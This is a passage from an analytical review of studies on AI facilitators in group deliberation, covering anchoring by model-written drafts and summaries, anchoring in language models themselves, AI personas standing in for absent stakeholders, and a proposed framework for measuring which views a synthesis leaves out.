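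This would still not separate anchoring from added standing. A further condition could present the same figures as a randomly generated example of how to write a split. If those figures influenced people just as strongly, anchoring would be the better explanation. If they had no influence, the original effect probably depended on people believing that a colleague held the view or that the facilitator took it seriously. The experiment could also give half the groups a fixed influence on the donations, which would remove their reward for agreeing.

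### Feeling included

After the last round, participants said which condition they preferred and why. Parisi and colleagues report a clear preference for having a facilitator. In comments explaining a preference for the summarising facilitator, 141 mentioned its recaps and 90 its inclusiveness. For the principles-based facilitator, 134 mentioned its questions and 106 its inclusiveness. The article's summary gives inclusiveness as the main reason, but it was the most common reason only when the two sets of comments are combined.

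The transcripts showed no sign that members took part more equally. Facilitated groups sent slightly fewer messages, and the variance between members barely changed. Parisi and colleagues call the mismatch an "illusion of inclusion" and warn that a facilitator can make a discussion seem fair without changing who speaks.

The warning is reasonable, but this experiment isn't strong evidence for it. People rated how heard they felt immediately after each chat, and the ratings were no higher in facilitated groups. The supposed illusion appears only when they later explained which facilitator they liked. The article also says participants trusted the process more when a facilitator was present, but none of the published survey questions is about trust.

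Counting messages is also a crude way to measure inclusion. If a quiet member suggests a split once and the facilitator makes the others respond to it, that member has gained influence without sending another message. And the groups were fairly balanced to begin with. Members sent five messages each on average and typically differed from that by about one and a half (a variance of 2.22), so there was little imbalance to correct.

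Facilitators took up much of the conversation. In the first experiment, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per chat, while the three people together wrote 116. Claude Haiku wrote far less than Gemini or GPT-5 mini, and its groups sent slightly more messages, but participants liked it least. A company that chose the facilitator participants liked most could end up with one that crowds them out.

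### Comparing AI with human facilitators

The charity experiments didn't include a human facilitator, so they leave open whether AI is to blame for the steering. A human chair who keeps repeating "fifty-fifty" might have the same effect. Parisi and colleagues argue that hardly anyone hires a facilitator for a five-minute meeting, so the realistic alternative to the software is no facilitator. That is a fair point for a team deciding whether to switch the software on.

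*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment, did make the comparison. It gave 281 groups of five a hidden-profile task, in which members had to combine their separate facts to identify the best of three cities for a sports event. Each group had either no facilitator, a single message encouraging members to share information, an untrained human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. Both the human and GPT-4o facilitators were told to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of pros and cons.

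Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with GPT-4o, compared with 47% with a human facilitator and 39% with none. GPT-4o singled out individual members in 68% of its messages, and the human facilitators in 25% of theirs. Yet people in the GPT-4o groups felt no more able to contribute than people in the others. Measured participation improved but the feeling of being included didn't, which is the reverse of the charity result. A trained facilitator might have done better than these volunteers, whose messages were typically nine words long.

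Better participation didn't lead to better decisions. Groups chose the best city 23% of the time with GPT-4o, 30% with a human and 31% with no facilitator, but these differences could be due to chance. Each member's own facts made the same wrong city look best, and facts about that city seemed to influence groups more than facts about the best one.

Newer facilitators have done better on an easier version of the problem. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members, or argued for another option when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It intervened only when GPT-5, prompted separately, rated the intervention as likely to help, and it wasn't told which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in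 15 of 46 groups without GPT-5, compared with 26 of 46 when it messaged everyone and the same number when it messaged members privately.

The members in this experiment started with information that favoured different candidates, so they had no shared wrong answer to abandon. That may explain why facilitation helped here and not in Alsobay's experiment, though the model was also newer and posted only when a message seemed useful. Some of the improvement may come from more groups reaching agreement, since facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 groups, most of them because someone didn't vote. As in the charity experiments, members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one. But the groups that received public messages revealed more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared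 with 1.7, so people can share more information without talking more equally.

The experiment didn't separate the effects of summaries from those of the other messages, so it can't show whether repeating people's points helped. A facilitator that helps a group find a correct answer could also steer a group in an arbitrary direction when the question has no correct answer, as with the charities.

### Keeping the facilitator from steering

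A group can use the model before the discussion starts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports on 391 small groups, some of whose members first thought through the topic with a chatbot instructed not to lead them. The study found that their discussions were of higher quality than those of people who had reflected alone (d = 0.27) or not at all (d = 0.31). These private conversations don't show one member's proposal to everyone else, but a biased chatbot could still influence many people in the same direction.

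Another option is to have people approve what the model does. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a platform that requires human involvement for most AI interventions in live discussions. Its AI flags possibly toxic comments, and a supervisor decides what to do about them. This should catch obvious mistakes, such as the wrong figure attributed to Swan. It would be less useful against repetition, because each message can be accurate even if the facilitator mentions one split five times and another only once.

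A later Google DeepMind study, *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), changed the facilitator's instructions. A model wrote 53 rules for facilitators, using transcripts of 300 discussions, participants' feedback and an AI judge's verdicts. One rule forbids example figures because they act as anchors, and another warns against immediately endorsing the first concrete proposal. Both rules address the problem that Parisi and colleagues suspected, but the study didn't test either one separately, so they aren't evidence that anchoring occurred.

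Groups using the new rules reported less friction than earlier groups whose facilitators followed instructions written by people, averaging 1.42 out of 5 compared with 1.60. Their facilitator also wrote 29% fewer words. The two sets of groups didn't differ significantly in how heard people felt or how often they agreed on a charity. Liu and colleagues compared two studies run at different times, and neither included groups without a facilitator, so the comparison can't show whether the new rules reduced steering.

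Saying less about figures may lead groups to leave more money unclaimed. In a separate task, members had to divide up to $10 among themselves, and the agreed shares fell short of the available money in 12 of 138 deals under the new rules, compared with 3 of 130 before. The difference could be due to chance, since it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. But someone who reads the figures back can catch a three-way split of $10 that adds up to only $9. Based on another of the 53 rules, a sensible time to do this is after the members have agreed and just before they enter their final choices.

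## Starting from the model's first draft

A chat facilitator can wait until members have agreed before it repeats their figures to them. But when teams sort interviews, comments or notes into themes, a model often reads the material first and proposes a list of themes, which people then edit. Here people are anchored by a set of categories, which affects what they think to compare.

Suppose neighbours want to know why their street floods after some storms and not others. They give a model their notes, and it sorts them under "heavy rain", "blocked drains" and "poor road surface". One neighbour had written that the water rose on a Tuesday, when the bins were out. The model correctly puts her note under "blocked drains". But someone reading the three headings is unlikely to check which storms fell on bin day, even if loose rubbish is blocking the drains.

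### Four experts and GPT-4's topics

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested how a model's list of suggestions affects experts. Four policy specialists analysed eight long interviews about AI policy in India, with suggestions from a January 2024 version of GPT-4. Current models are much stronger, so GPT-4's mistakes are now mainly of historical interest, but people's reactions to a ready-made list may have changed less.

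In the first stage, the experts drew up topics from four of the interviews. Two of them worked without GPT-4's suggestions. They found 14 and 21 topics, which they merged into a list of 27. The other two received GPT-4's list of 22 topics and its label for each paragraph. They found 14 and 12 topics, which they merged into a list of 12. They mostly grouped or removed GPT-4's topics and seldom added their own.

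The gap could simply reflect who was in which pair, since each side had only two people, who apparently read different interviews. The final list of 20 topics, which all four experts met and agreed on, is more informative. GPT-4 had missed five of those topics entirely. One was "policing and surveillance", which the experts firmly defended although it took up little of the interviews. Choi and colleagues describe the missing topics as uncommon, but "civil society advocacy" covered 16.4% of the material in this stage. The group could recover these topics because half its members had started without the model's list.

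In the second stage, each expert labelled two new interviews with the 20 agreed topics. One interview already had GPT-4's labels and the other had none. Choi and colleagues measured how far each expert agreed with GPT-4 using Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Expert | Agreement with GPT-4, labels hidden | Agreement with GPT-4, labels shown | Words per minute, labels hidden | Words per minute, labels shown |
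|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | – | – |

Average agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.72, and average speed rose from 96 to 225 words per minute. The speeds exclude the fourth expert, who was interrupted. The third expert worked almost four times as fast with the labels but agreed with GPT-4 hardly any more than before, so saving time doesn't always mean deferring to its labels.

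Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ for the rise in agreement. Their test treats the 176 paragraphs in each condition as independent, although they came from only four experts. A test on the four experts' own changes gives a p-value of about 0.09. All four moved in the same direction, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

### Why agreement with a shared draft proves little

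Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. The suggestions probably did cause the extra agreement, but an expert might also accept a label because it is right and she would have missed it, in which case the model has corrected her. The experiment had no answer key, so it can't distinguish anchoring from correction. Only one expert labeled each interview without suggestions, so we also don't know how often two unaided experts would have agreed. An agreement of 0.44 with GPT-4 might be as high as the agreement between two experts.

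A team that sees high agreement after everyone has read the same draft faces the same problem. Suppose a model assigns a theme to a comment, and two reviewers check it. Each reviewer approves the theme without much thought with probability a. Otherwise she judges it for herself, and approves 80% of correct themes and 20% of wrong ones. The chance that both approve is:

correct theme: [a + (1 − a) × 0.8]²

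wrong theme: [a + (1 − a) × 0.2]²

If both reviewers always judge for themselves (a = 0), they both approve 64% of correct themes and 4% of wrong ones, so their joint approval is 16 times as likely for a correct theme as for a wrong one. If a is 0.6, they both approve about 85% of correct themes and 46% of wrong ones, and the ratio falls to 1.8. Someone who had thought the theme equally likely to be right or wrong should be 94% sure it is right after two independent approvals, but only 65% sure after two anchored ones. About nine anchored approvals would provide as much evidence as two independent ones.

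Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. All nine could accept a vague theme such as "community concerns" for the same reason. Later evaluations of the British government's Consult tool involved many more reviewers than Choi's experiment, but those reviewers also started from the model's labels, so their high agreement with the model has the same weakness.

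### When a summary changes the tone

People can also take their tone from a summary. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise Amazon reviews and news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the label changed in 26.42% of cases. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer to the first third of its source than to the middle. However, a comment's position in a list had no meaningful effect in the DeliberationBank study.

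Most of the six models were small or old, but the two newest didn't do better. Alessa and colleagues report in a reply to peer reviewers that these two changed the label of 42% and 46% of the interviews, compared with 22–26% for the other four.

A changed label doesn't always mean a distorted summary. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), includes a review of a tablet whose owner enjoyed its apps and found it light, attractive and sometimes very fast. But it had too little storage, and she was sending it back. GPT-3.5's summary kept the apps, the storage problem and the return but dropped the praise for its speed and looks. The label went from neutral to negative, but the summary reported her verdict correctly, and a shopper might find it more useful than the original.

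The labels are also unreliable. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's ratings matched the customers' own star ratings 92% of the time. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were unrelated, the two labels would differ in about 15% of cases (1 − 0.92²) even if no summary changed the tone. Three of the models had rates of only 14.5–16% on the Amazon reviews. The mistakes are probably related, since a confusing review tends to produce a confusing summary, so the share of false alarms should be below 15%. Still, 26.42% is likely an overestimate.

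One peer reviewer objected that the study didn't compare the models with human summarisers, and that choosing what to emphasise is part of summarising. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers aren't feasible, so what matters is whether the models' errors are acceptable. That is a fair answer for a shopping website, but a team of six with one set of workshop notes could easily ask a member to write the summary, and would want to know whether that summary would be better than the model's.

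To find out whether a change of tone affects decisions, the researchers asked 70 people whether they would buy various products. Those who read the original reviews said yes in 52% of cases, and those who read the models' summaries in 84%. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports this as customers being 32% more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary. The difference is 32 percentage points, and it applies only to summaries the researchers chose because they had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In the earlier version of the study, which covered four of the models, only about 4% of review summaries did this, while a larger share made a positive review sound neutral.

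The experiment shows that a large change of tone can change a decision, but it isn't evidence of anchoring, because people who read only the summary had no other information to adjust towards. To test for anchoring, researchers would have to give people the summary first and then the full review, and see whether they still judged the product more favourably than people who had read only the review.

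### A first draft in a meeting

In Learning for Sustainability's essay *AI and the authority of the first synthesis*, a practitioner who works with groups on planning and evaluation describes how this can happen in a team. The writer thinks the main danger is that people start improving a fluent draft before questioning how it frames the issue. They correct the wording under each heading without asking whether the headings are right. Human facilitators' drafts have always had this effect, but a model can produce a polished draft within minutes, and nobody in the room wrote it.

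The essay's main example is more encouraging. A small team was developing a strategy but kept returning to the way it already organised its work. The writer asked an AI tool for a first draft, told the team that AI had written it, and invited them to test it. The draft covered more functions and practical requirements than the team had named. They then rewrote much of it, removing what didn't fit and adding what they knew.

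This is one person's account of one team, with no comparison group, so it can't show that the draft improved the strategy. It does suggest that a draft can widen a discussion when people are already stuck in their own way of seeing the problem. The team had also talked for some time before seeing the draft, which may have made them more willing to criticize it. The writer gives much of the credit to telling them that AI had written it. But the experts in *The LLM Effect* also knew that the suggestions they received came from a model, and they still moved towards them, so disclosure is unlikely to be enough.

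Learning for Sustainability recommends asking what feels missing or too tidy, and what another group might have said differently. These questions are easy to ask and make it acceptable to reject the draft's structure, but the essay doesn't test whether they work.

### Do models anchor too?

A model may itself be anchored by something it reads before it writes, such as an organiser's guess about what residents want. Researchers have mostly studied this with numbers, using the same method as Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. They give the model a high or a low number, ask it to estimate something, and calculate an anchoring index:

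index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. In the original wheel experiment, the index was (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Later experiments with people have typically found 0.4 to 0.6.

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions. For 60 of these, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than some number, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. The other 40 came after an irrelevant statement, such as that a slot machine had stopped on 114. The researchers found anchoring on between 22% and 61% of the questions, depending on the model. The two reasoning models, which work through a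 problem before answering, had the lowest rates. One of them, Qwen3, was anchored on only 5% of the questions with an irrelevant number but on a third of the higher-or-lower questions.

These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds the researchers chose. For the higher-or-lower questions, they required an index above 0.4, so Tversky and Kahneman's own result would not have counted. For the irrelevant numbers, they counted any consistent change of more than 20% on average, even if the answers moved away from the anchor.

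The effect was weaker in *Anchors in the Machine*, where Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six small, older models. He calculated the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, rather than asking for one estimate. Replacing an anchor of 10 with one of 65 raised the expected answer by a median of 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 for people in the wheel experiment. As he points out, the human figure comes from a single question and the models' figure from several, so this doesn't prove that people are easier to anchor.

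*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) has a better comparison, because it used 62 questions that people had answered in an earlier study. The questions came from a game in which players predict things like temperatures and share prices. GPT-4's average index was 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people. It followed other players' predictions especially closely, sometimes matching them exactly. That can be reasonable, since a forecast from someone who may know more is a good reason to change an estimate, unlike a number on a wheel. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o still followed the predictions when told to ignore them, which is clearly a failure.

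Asking the models to reason step by step, state general principles first, or reflect on their answers didn't reliably help either. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the best method was to have the model set standards for a good answer before giving one. This reduced anchoring from 34.7% to 24.7% of questions for a small Llama model but made no difference for a small Qwen model. Giving the Llama model relevant background knowledge raised the rate to 50.5%.

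Showing GPT-4 a high prediction and a low one together often kept its answer close to the one it gave without them. On one question, it answered 68 when it saw no predictions. When it saw only the high prediction, its average answer was about 76, and when it saw only the low one, about 61, even when it reasoned step by step. With both, the average was 68.5. This worked on eight of the 12 questions Lou and Sun tried, those where the predictions lay on either side of GPT-4's original answer, so that their effects cancelled as opposite errors do in a group's average. On the other four, the answer still shifted a long way.

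### From numbers to summaries

These experiments show that a number in the prompt can change a model's numerical answer, but none involved writing a summary. The idea that a summary will stick to an earlier draft or an organiser's list of themes is only an inference, though a plausible one, since the list is part of the text that the model continues. But a list is often also an instruction, so a model that uses all ten themes an official supplies may just be doing what she asked.

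Researchers could test this inference directly by giving a model the same 40 comments several times, sometimes with no earlier summary and sometimes with one that omits a theme several people raised. They would then count how often the theme appears in the new summaries. They should also tell the model to disregard the earlier summary, as in Lou and Sun's experiment, so that copying from it would count as an error.

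The evidence on people is closer to the real task, because Choi's experts were choosing topics. But they worked alone in the second stage, so the result is about individuals reading a model's labels. A group arguing over a draft might behave differently.

### Three ways to loosen a first draft

People could write down their own views before they see the model's. Their first thoughts may then anchor them, but different people will start from different places, which is better for the group than a shared anchor. Bhatia, Bhatia and colleagues propose such a system in *Guided Sensemaking*. Participants write an answer while one AI agent asks questions about it and another draws a map of their claims and reasons. A third agent adds their points to a shared map, with links to the original posts, but only after they submit the answer. The system doesn't write an overall summary.

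The 2026 proposal's creators have yet to evaluate their design, and their own example shows that a map can flatten a contribution too. A student writes that collaborative documents can be confusing, especially spreadsheets with many rows and columns. The map records this as "Collaborative editing is confusing", which leaves out the detail about spreadsheets. The student can check and revise the text before submitting it, but might not notice the omission.

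Some indirect evidence supports starting separately. In *The LLM Effect*, the experts who worked without GPT-4's suggestions supplied the topics it had missed. Brainstorming experiments also show that people produce more ideas when they work apart and pool them later. But none of these studies tested whether writing first makes people less influenced by a draft they read afterwards.

Labelling without the model also takes longer. At the average speeds in Choi's experiment, a 10,000-word transcript takes about 104 minutes to label unaided and 44 minutes with suggestions. As a compromise, a team could label a fifth of the transcript before seeing the suggestions, then use them to label the whole transcript. This would take about 65 minutes, and the team could compare its two sets of labels for that fifth to see how much the suggestions changed its labelling.

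Showing a group two rival syntheses has better direct support, but the evidence covers only GPT-4 and numerical questions. Two drafts from the same model may share blind spots, as when both predictions in Lou and Sun's experiment lay on the same side. Making the drafts differ in structure as well as wording should help. If the neighbours had received one synthesis organised by cause and another by date and weekday, the second would have put the bin-day storms next to each other.

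The third option is to delay the draft until the group has discussed the material. The strategy team's experience fits this approach, as does Li and colleagues' finding that stories were more varied when people wrote the plan before AI took over. But neither example includes a comparison of early and late drafts. Delay also has a drawback for groups that are struggling to begin, or in which the most senior person will frame the discussion first if the model doesn't.

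An experiment could compare all three by giving teams notes that contain a hidden pattern, like the storms on bin day. Some teams would get a draft at the start, some would get one after sorting the notes themselves, some would get two rival drafts, and some would get none. Counting how many teams in each group found the pattern would show whether a remedy helped them understand the notes. Measuring how much they agreed with one another would not show this.

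## Adding missing views instead of seeking agreement

If nobody in a discussion rents, cycles or works nights, rearranging the group's comments won't show what such people would have said. Some researchers therefore have a model add outside views using personas, which are descriptions of people for the model to imitate. Personas can also make brainstorming ideas more varied, but here researchers use them to represent people who are affected by a decision but absent from the discussion.

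### Two AI roles in Dutch climate discussions

In *Consensus or Diversity?*, a 2026 study from Delft University of Technology, Xia, Wang and colleagues gave the same model, DeepSeek-V4, two different roles. They wanted to reduce group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. One explanation is that such groups mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Another is that members adjust their views to fit in.

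The persona agent drew on a Dutch survey of the backgrounds, attitudes and arguments of more than 12,000 people. The researchers grouped similar respondents and had a model write a profile of each group. During a discussion, the agent chose a profile whose view seemed to be missing and adopted that persona to find objections to what the students had said. It then searched a collection of documents for evidence and posted a card describing the persona, followed by its counterarguments. The summarising agent searched the same documents but described the students' common ground and remaining disagreements, then suggested a compromise or a next step.

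Sixteen master's students took part in four groups of four. Each group had a 15-minute session with each agent and discussed a different policy each time. One policy would require homeowners to make their buildings more energy-efficient, and the other would expand wind power in the North Sea. In each of five rounds, the students chatted for two and a half minutes, then the chat froze for half a minute while the agent posted its message. The students stated their position on the policy before and after each session, and rated the discussion at the end.

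| Measure | Persona agent | Summarising agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI broadened the arguments (average rating) | 5.17 | 3.98 |
| AI eased the pressure to fit in (average rating) | 4.50 | 3.86 |
| Understanding other opinions, considering the public good, limiting domination by a few | better | – |
| Information gained, willingness to listen, satisfaction | better | – |
| Finding common ground | – | better |
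| Equal and respectful treatment, empathy | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Groups' average position | most became more moderate | two of four became more extreme |

The first row partly confirms that the agents worked as designed. Students rated whether the AI had brought in missing arguments, which only one agent was designed to do. The summarising agent likewise did better at finding common ground, which was its task. The ratings for understanding and satisfaction are more informative because either agent could have done well on them.

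With the persona agent, fewer students moved further in the direction their group already leaned, and more kept their original position. About the same number moved against their group's leaning with either agent. The persona agent therefore seems to have prevented some shifts towards the extreme without persuading more students to move the other way. Preventing those shifts can still make a group's average more moderate, if one member moves against the group's leaning and nobody moves further towards it.

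Four groups are too few to show that the agents caused this difference. Two groups became more extreme with the summarising agent. Even if neither did so with the persona agent, both shifts would fall in the summarising sessions by chance one time in four. The groups also started from different average positions and discussed a different policy with each agent. Xia and colleagues call their findings "descriptive rather than conclusive", although they write in their abstract that the persona agent "reduced polarization". Every session included an AI agent, so nobody can tell whether the summaries pushed groups towards the extreme or failed to stop a shift that would have happened anyway.

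A more moderate group isn't necessarily better informed. The persona agent looked for disagreement whatever the group believed, so a group that started out right would have heard arguments against its correct view. Its messages also combined a character, a counterargument and evidence, so an agent that posted the same evidence without a character might have done as well. Xia and colleagues suspect that the arguments mattered more than the personas, which lacked the social presence of real group members.

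### Whether a persona is a stereotype

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes an earlier trial of AI personas at a student assembly on making a campus more sustainable. GPT-4o received a live transcript and invented people with a stake in the decision, such as a local shopkeeper worried about costs. The 19 delegates agreed strongly that this started discussion about missing perspectives, and they included some of the invented shopkeepers' concerns in their questions to an expert panel. But they left out most of the AI's questions, and found some of them too general or redundant. One delegate warned that the tool could become a "poor substitute" for inviting a wider range of people. The trial had no comparison group, and Fulay and Roy didn't ask any real shopkeepers whether the invented ones represented their views.

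*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from four models with answers from 3,200 people. Some participants wrote as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. For several groups, including people with impaired vision, the models' answers were often closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers. When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to "fully see the images of crowds at the border". The researchers think this happens because much of the text that names a group comes from people outside it.

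Those models date from 2023, but newer ones make related mistakes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. The larger models exaggerated the influence of identity at least as much as the smallest one.

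On climate opinion, the subject closest to the Dutch experiment, the error was partly in the opposite direction. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, gave six models profiles of 978 Americans. The models' answers varied 27.9% less than the real ones, and they made unconcerned groups seem more concerned and concerned groups less so. In the models' answers, women also worried more than men in every racial group, whereas Black women in the survey were slightly less concerned than Black men. So models can make groups look too different or too similar, and a discussion group has no way of knowing which has happened.

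These results count less against the Dutch personas than they seem to, because both survey studies gave the models respondents' demographic details but not their opinions. Chen's team limits its conclusions to that method. The Dutch profiles started from attitudes and arguments that people had given. Wang and colleagues also accept that personas may usefully supplement human participants, and suggest describing personas by behaviour or political outlook instead of identity.

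But a profile that summarises hundreds of respondents is also a synthesis and can flatten their views. A profile of "rural sceptics" may leave out one farmer's unusual objection to wind turbines before any discussion begins. The survey also can't show how that farmer would answer a point a student makes during the discussion, so the model has to invent the reply. A simpler agent could just quote a real respondent's argument and report how many others made it. It would be less lively, but participants wouldn't mistake the model's guess for the farmer's opinion.

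### Whether added views crowd people out

Every message from an agent takes time that members could have used to talk. In the Dutch sessions, the chat was frozen for a sixth of the time. Both agents caused the same interruption, so comparing them doesn't show how much it harmed the discussion.

Better evidence comes from a four-day experiment with 221 students in nine online discussions, reported in *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026). Some discussions had no AI, some had ordinary AI participants and some had AI participants with personas. The share of students who received no reply fell from 63% without AI to 27% with ordinary AI and 21% with personas. Replies by the AI may account for some of that fall, so it doesn't show whether students answered one another more often.

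The students' own comments also became more varied. Their average similarity, measured with embeddings, was 0.40 without AI and 0.30–0.31 with it. We would expect the opposite if the crowding-out objection were right. The result is also surprising because in the researchers' separate simulations of Reddit discussions, AI comments were far more alike than human ones, even with personas. Perhaps an AI comment gives people something to react to even when it isn't original. But there were only nine discussions, so one unusually lively thread could account for much of the difference.

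A group may also tolerate an added view and then ignore it. In the workplace experiment with three senior members and one junior, AI counterarguments did not reduce the number of messages juniors sent, and they raised juniors' satisfaction with the process from 3.79 to 4.92 out of 7 (*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*). But the final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, add that a dominant majority may rebut the AI to strengthen its own position without engaging with the dissent behind the AI's argument.

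The most serious form of crowding out happens before the meeting, when an organiser decides to use a persona instead of inviting a real person. Fulay and Roy list this among the risks, and improving the persona doesn't remove it, because a more convincing persona of a night worker makes it easier not to invite a real one. An organiser could instead treat each persona the tool proposes as a suggestion of whom to invite next.

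A chatbot can also help people think without supplying anyone's view. The one in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* had instructions not to invent counterarguments just to challenge the user or try to make anyone less extreme. This approach avoids stereotypes, but it can't give a group information that none of its members has.

### Measuring what a statement leaves out

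Once someone has raised a missing view, it can still disappear from the final text. Enríquez and colleagues call preserving minority perspectives in a synthesis a "non-trivial demand". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2026 proposal by Wajdi Zaghouani, would check for such losses with three measures. Software first turns the comments into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters. It then splits a draft statement into clauses and finds each cluster's match, meaning the highest similarity between any clause and any comment in the cluster. With Σ standing for a sum:

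coverage = Σ (weight of cluster × its match) / Σ weights

diversity = Σ (salience of cluster × its match) / Σ saliences, for minority clusters only

erasure = Σ salience of comment × (1 − its match), for comments marked as important criticisms

Salience is a score for how much a cluster or comment matters. A cluster counts as a minority if it is smaller than the median, or if participants or facilitators say that the draft under-represents it. The software flags any cluster with a match below 0.7 and chooses the draft with the highest total:

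score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Endorsement is how far people are expected to support the draft, and the four weights add up to 1.

Suppose six neighbours discuss closing their street to cars:

1. Children could play outside again.
2. A car nearly hit my son here.
3. More parents would let their children walk to school.
4. The café could put tables outside.
5. My shop needs deliveries in the morning.
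6. An ambulance takes my husband to dialysis three times a week, and he can't walk to the corner.

The first three comments form a cluster about children, the next two a cluster about business, and the last stands alone. A model's first draft supports the closure for the children's sake and allows café tables and morning deliveries. A second draft adds, "Vehicles taking patients to hospital may stop at the door." Suppose the dialysis comment has a salience of 0.9 and is the only one marked as an important criticism. With invented similarities, the measures come out as follows:

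| | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Match for children | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Match for business | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Match for dialysis | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Coverage, clusters weighted equally | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Coverage, clusters weighted by size | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Diversity | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Erasure | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Expected endorsement | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The dialysis cluster falls below 0.7 in the first draft, so the software flags it. Coverage alone would be a poor warning, especially when larger clusters count for more, because it stays at 0.77 even with the most urgent comment missing. If endorsement has a weight of 0.4 and the other measures 0.2 each, and clusters count equally in coverage, the second draft scores 0.59 and the first 0.43. But if endorsement's weight rises above about 0.67, with the remaining weight still split equally among the other measures, the first draft scores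 higher and the dialysis comment is left out.

Because the measures rely on embeddings, they can also miss a reversed meaning, so someone has to read the drafts. A third draft might read, "Vehicles taking patients to hospital must stop at the corner." It could match the dialysis comment as closely as the second draft does and score well on every measure, even though the man can't walk to the corner.

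### Tracing each clause and approving the text

For this reason, Zaghouani would link each clause to the comments behind it. One model scores how closely each comment resembles the clause. The system then runs a knockout test, which removes a comment and generates the text again to see whether the clause changes. It also adds any explicit references between participants and gives each link a confidence level. The dialysis patient's wife could look up what her comment had influenced. She would find nothing in the first draft and the sentence about the corner in the third.

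Knockout tests work best for points that only one person made. If the software removes the comment about the near miss, two others about children remain and the clause will probably survive, making it look as if the near miss had no influence. Removing all three comments together would be a fairer test. Links to individual comments can also expose people. Only one household on the street has a dialysis patient, so a link to a comment about dialysis could identify it. Zaghouani recognises that detailed attribution may discourage people from speaking frankly.

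A participant who thinks a clause misrepresents her can challenge it in up to 100 words and choose among two or three new versions. In the proposal's example, 200 people discuss transport and 12 want vehicles that wheelchairs can enter. The draft mentions only "inclusive design", and one of the 12 has it corrected. This goes further than the private critiques sent to the Habermas Machine, because each objection is tied to a particular clause and recorded. Before the text becomes final, a random selection of participants reviews it, the system revises it, and everyone votes.

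The right to challenge a text matters more to the 12 than the facilitator's veto does. A challenge forces the group to reconsider the text if enough participants support it, and the suggested threshold is 20%. In a group of 200 that is 40 people, so the 12 could not reach it on their own. If the challenge failed, they would depend on the facilitator, who can veto any text but must give reasons.

Zaghouani's framework has not been tried. He reports no results from participants or working software, and his transport example is invented. The 0.7 threshold still has to be compared with human judgments of fair representation. He outlines a trial with about 750 people that would cost $11,000–15,000. It would include versions without source links and versions without challenges, which is useful because these features might add little.

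### Who decides what is weighty, and how much fits

Salience combines a cluster's rarity, how distinctive its subject is, and how important participants say it is. Software can calculate the first two, but neither shows that a comment matters. A proposal to paint the street purple would be rare and distinctive, as the dialysis comment is. Only people can judge which one is important, so the result depends heavily on whose flags count. If members can flag their own comments, everyone has a reason to do so, but if flags need others' support, a lone member with an unfamiliar problem can still be overlooked.

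Zaghouani proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for the four weights before the discussion and sign them as a "deliberation constitution". Early agreement makes it harder to adjust the weights to suit a favoured draft. However, Zaghouani also suggests giving diversity more weight in early rounds and endorsement more in the final ones. In the street example, that could restore the dialysis clause in the second round and remove it again in the last. A group could prevent this by requiring a recorded reason for dropping any flagged comment, whatever the score. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which is about choosing arguments for deliberative polls, similarly favours rules that users can set and others can audit.

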